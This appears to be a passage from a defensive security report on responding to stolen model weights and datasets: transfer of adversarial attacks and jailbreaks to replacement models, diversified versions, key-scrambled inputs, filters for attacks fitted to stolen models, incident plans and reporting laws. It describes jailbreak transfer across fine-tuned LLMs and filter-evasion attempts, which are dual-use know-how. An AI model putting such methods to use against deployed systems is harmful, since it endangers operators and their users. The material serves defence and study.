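| Task and replacement | Success on the leaked model | Success on the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| File types, plain retraining, 10 bytes changed | 90% | 35% |
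| Four image tasks, retrained with extra data | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| Everyday objects, replacements chosen to differ | 100% | 19% |
| Skin cancer, replacements chosen to differ | 100% | 13% |
| Faces, replacements chosen to differ | 100% | 2% |

The first row comes from Nasr and colleagues, the second from Shan and colleagues, and the last three from Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*. Some figures are 100 percent because Ding and colleagues counted only attacks that had worked on the earlier model. The studies also allowed different changes to the input, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, retraining isn't a dependable remedy by itself, since the attacks lost more than half their strength in one case but only about a tenth in another.

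The 35 percent also assumes an attacker who designs each attack on one model. Nasr and colleagues had the attacker train several models from different random starts and look for changes that fooled all of them. As the number of models grew, the success rate approached that of a direct attack on the target. This method requires similar training data and some computing power. An intruder who copied the dataset and the training code has most of what they need, so plain retraining helps less after a theft of data than after a theft of weights alone.

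Continuing to train the leaked model is probably weaker still. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that attacks designed against a model after one pass through the training data remain partly effective after later passes. For language models, Tan and colleagues showed that an attacker can train a classifier to predict which jailbreaks will still work after a developer fine-tunes the model, then rewrite prompts to make them more likely to work. *REPRO* (2026), which generates jailbreaks automatically, found that attacks on xAI's Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but didn't measure the rate.

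Switching to a very different model can make attacks designed on the old one useless. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) tested tools that alter photographs so that face recognition will misidentify the people in them. An early version of one tool, Fawkes, failed against every model it wasn't designed for. Another tool, LowKey, fooled the standard models but not one based on CLIP, a newer kind of image model. CLIP was still vulnerable to attacks designed on it, so someone who stole the new model could design new attacks against it.

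### Making the replacement different

Ding and colleagues trained 50 versions of each model on the original data plus artificial pictures unrelated to the task. The added pictures differed between versions, so each version learned slightly different irrelevant patterns. They then built a sequence of eight versions. At each step, they designed attacks on all the earlier versions and chose the candidate that best resisted those attacks. This selection probably explains much of the difference between their results and those of Shan and colleagues, who also added artificial pictures but picked the next version at random. Accuracy on the everyday objects fell only from 92.1 to 91.4 percent.

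A developer can train these versions in advance and swap one in as soon as it detects a theft. Training took 34.8 seconds per pass through the everyday-object data on a single graphics card. At 100 passes, the number Shan and colleagues used for the same task, one version takes about an hour and all 50 take about two days. That is manageable for a small classifier, but Ding and colleagues found that the method took too much computation to test on large datasets, and training 50 spare versions of a frontier language model would be impractical. The developer also has to store the spare versions where the intruder couldn't have reached them.

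The protection weakens if thefts continue. On the everyday objects, an attacker who had stolen the first seven versions fooled the eighth 75.2 percent of the time.

Collecting new data would make a replacement model differ more from the stolen one, but can take far too long. Shan and colleagues mention a collection of 10,015 pictures of skin lesions that took 20 years to assemble, and a cancer database that had taken 17 years and $500 million.

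Google chose a change that adds less than a microsecond of processing per file. Before Magika's replacement reads a file, a program scrambles the bytes with a secret key, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. More rounds made the model much less accurate. The developers train the network on bytes scrambled with the same key. Nasr and colleagues tested this defense against an attacker who had trained 512 models with other keys. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack worked 20 percent of the time, and some of those errors may have been mistakes the model would have made anyway.

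Training a model to read bytes scrambled with a secret key gives it something like the short secret that protects an encrypted message, but this key is harder to replace. The network has learned to read bytes scrambled with that one key, so changing it requires retraining. An intruder who copies both the key and the weights can still attack the model directly. Nasr and colleagues also doubt that the method would suit harder tasks, where scrambling might destroy the patterns a model needs.

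### Recognising attacks designed on the stolen model

An operator who knows which model the thief has can look for inputs that fit it suspiciously well. An attacker keeps adjusting an input until the stolen model is almost certain of the wrong answer. The same input may fool the replacement too, but the replacement is usually less certain. Shan and colleagues measure this gap as

Δ(x) = J(new model, x, y) − J(stolen model, x, y)

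where y is the answer the new model gives and J is the loss. If thieves have taken several versions, the operator uses the largest gap. The filter rejects x when the gap is above a limit set from ordinary inputs.

Suppose the stolen model gives the wrong label for an attack picture a probability of 99.9 percent, and the new model gives it 40 percent. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, the two models' losses differ by about 0.92. If they instead give the correct label for an ordinary picture probabilities of 95 and 93 percent, the difference is about 0.02. In the tests on everyday objects, the difference stayed below about 0.5 for ordinary pictures and averaged 1.62 for attacks designed on one stolen version.

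After one theft, the filter caught at least 98.9 percent of the attacks while rejecting 1 percent of honest inputs. On a service with a million uploads a day, it would wrongly reject 10,000 pictures. An attacker with seven stolen versions can look for inputs that work on all of them, but these fit each version less closely. The average gap then fell to 0.60, and the filter caught 81 percent of the attacks even though it rejected 5 percent of honest inputs. At that false-alarm rate, the system survived an average of at least seven thefts before attacks succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Combining a similar filter with Ding's selected versions lowered the 75.2 percent above to 22.5 percent.

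Running the old model alongside the new one can also reveal failed attacks, because the two models will answer them differently. A cluster of such disagreements would be useful evidence that somebody is using the stolen copy, though honest inputs also cause some.

The filter gets slower with every theft because it has to run each stolen version on every input. After seven thefts, an answer from the small classifier takes 35 milliseconds instead of 5. The next intruder also finds all the old versions in one place. Shan and colleagues tried several ways to evade the filter, such as making the attack fit the stolen model less well. Most of these attacks then failed on the new model, but the researchers expect someone to find better ones. The tests covered only image classifiers, so they don't show whether the method would recognise a jailbreak.

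### Response plans and the map of shared assets

These decisions are easier to make before a break-in. Comiter wants operators to work out the most likely ways an adversary would use an attack and to write a plan for each. A social network might plan to move uploads to human reviewers, and a police force might plan to send officers to a junction where someone has tampered with a sign.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend that the US government write formal plans for specific scenarios, define triggers for using them, and test them with regular drills. They warn that the theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. This is another reason to act even when an intruder hasn't reached the weights yet.

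Comiter also proposes a map of which systems share datasets, models and tools. If somebody steals a dataset, the operator can look up every model trained on it without a new investigation. The map should also record which models were fine-tuned from others, since a fine-tuned model inherits some of the original's weaknesses even if it never used the stolen data directly. For each model, the map can usefully include what harm a failure would cause, what could replace the model for a few days, and how long retraining takes.

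### One stolen dataset and three models

Suppose a company has trained three models on one collection of labelled pictures. The first checks new customers' faces against their passports, the second filters uploaded pictures, and the third helps staff search old photographs. An intruder has copied only the collection. The company estimates the following for the next month.

| Model | Chance of an attack that succeeds | Loss from it | Expected loss | Cost of full human review |
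|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 10% | $5,000,000 | $500,000 | $60,000 |
| Upload filter | 40% | $300,000 | $120,000 | $900,000 |
| Photo search | 1% | $20,000 | $200 | $30,000 |

The figures are invented, but they lead to a clear order:

1. In the first hour, close the intruder's access, save the logs and look up the collection on the map.
2. The same day, have people confirm every identity check. This is worthwhile if it prevents more than 12 percent of the expected loss.
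3. Also that day, tighten the upload filter's threshold. Reviewing every upload would cost more than the expected loss, so have people check only the 5 percent that score closest to the limit. At $45,000, this has to prevent 37.5 percent of the loss to pay for itself.
4. During the next few days, train surrogates on the stolen collection, as the intruder would, and attack all three models. Use the results to correct the estimates.
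5. Replace the identity check, then the upload filter. Change something that the collection doesn't reveal, such as the way a program prepares the pictures, because the intruder can train as many surrogates on the old data as they like.
6. Leave the photo search until its next planned update.

The filter is the most likely target, but replacing it is the second priority because its failures do less harm. If the intruder had also copied the filter's weights and threshold, it would be more likely to fail, and replacing it might become the first priority.

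### Legal duties to protect and report

Three recent sets of rules cover the security of the largest general-purpose models, but not of ordinary fraud detectors or content filters. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

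| Rules | Time limit for reporting | Reading code, data or filters without taking weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly reportable, if the breach is serious enough |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not reportable by itself |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not reportable by itself |

Under the safety and security chapter of the EU code, developers should protect their models against outsiders and insiders throughout development. The chapter's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes, but isn't limited to, the theft of weights, so the theft of a whole code repository might count. A single look at a threshold file probably wouldn't, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by harm such as death, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure.

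California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Even a complete theft can therefore go unreported while the thief is still preparing an attack. New York's legislature first passed a broader rule that could make access to weights reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's but set a shorter time limit for reporting.

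Other laws may apply to the same intrusion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty could apply if an intruder copies a training set of customers' faces, but might not if the intruder copies only the filter trained on them. Often no reporting rule mentions the files most useful for attacking a model.

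### Whom to tell

Because the law requires so little, the operator mostly has to decide whom to warn. Other organisations may use the same dataset, model or labelling contractor, and they can't protect themselves against a theft they haven't heard of. Comiter's map helps only those who learn that an asset on it has leaked. A warning can also help the victim. When Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in, it hadn't identified its attacker, but it traced the attack within days with OpenAI's help.

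A public announcement also reaches the intruder. They may delete evidence, move to an account the company hasn't found, or use the attack before a replacement is ready. If the announcement explains how the company noticed them, they can avoid the same mistake next time. Other attackers learn that a stolen copy exists and may offer to buy it.

Replacing the model can give the same warning, because an intruder who regularly tests the service will notice that its answers have changed. An operator can make this less obvious by releasing the new version as part of a normal update, but only if the update isn't months away.

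The operator can usually warn the people at risk without going public. It can privately tell those who share the asset what the intruder reached and when, and leave out how it detected the intrusion. Reports to an authority can also be confidential, and California exempts its incident reports from the state's public-records law. The operator can publish more once the replacement is running, as Google's researchers did with Magika. Private warnings do leak, and the intruder may work for one of the organisations that receive them. But staying silent to protect the investigation leaves other people at risk, and it is hard to justify once the operator knows that somebody else's model depends on the stolen files.
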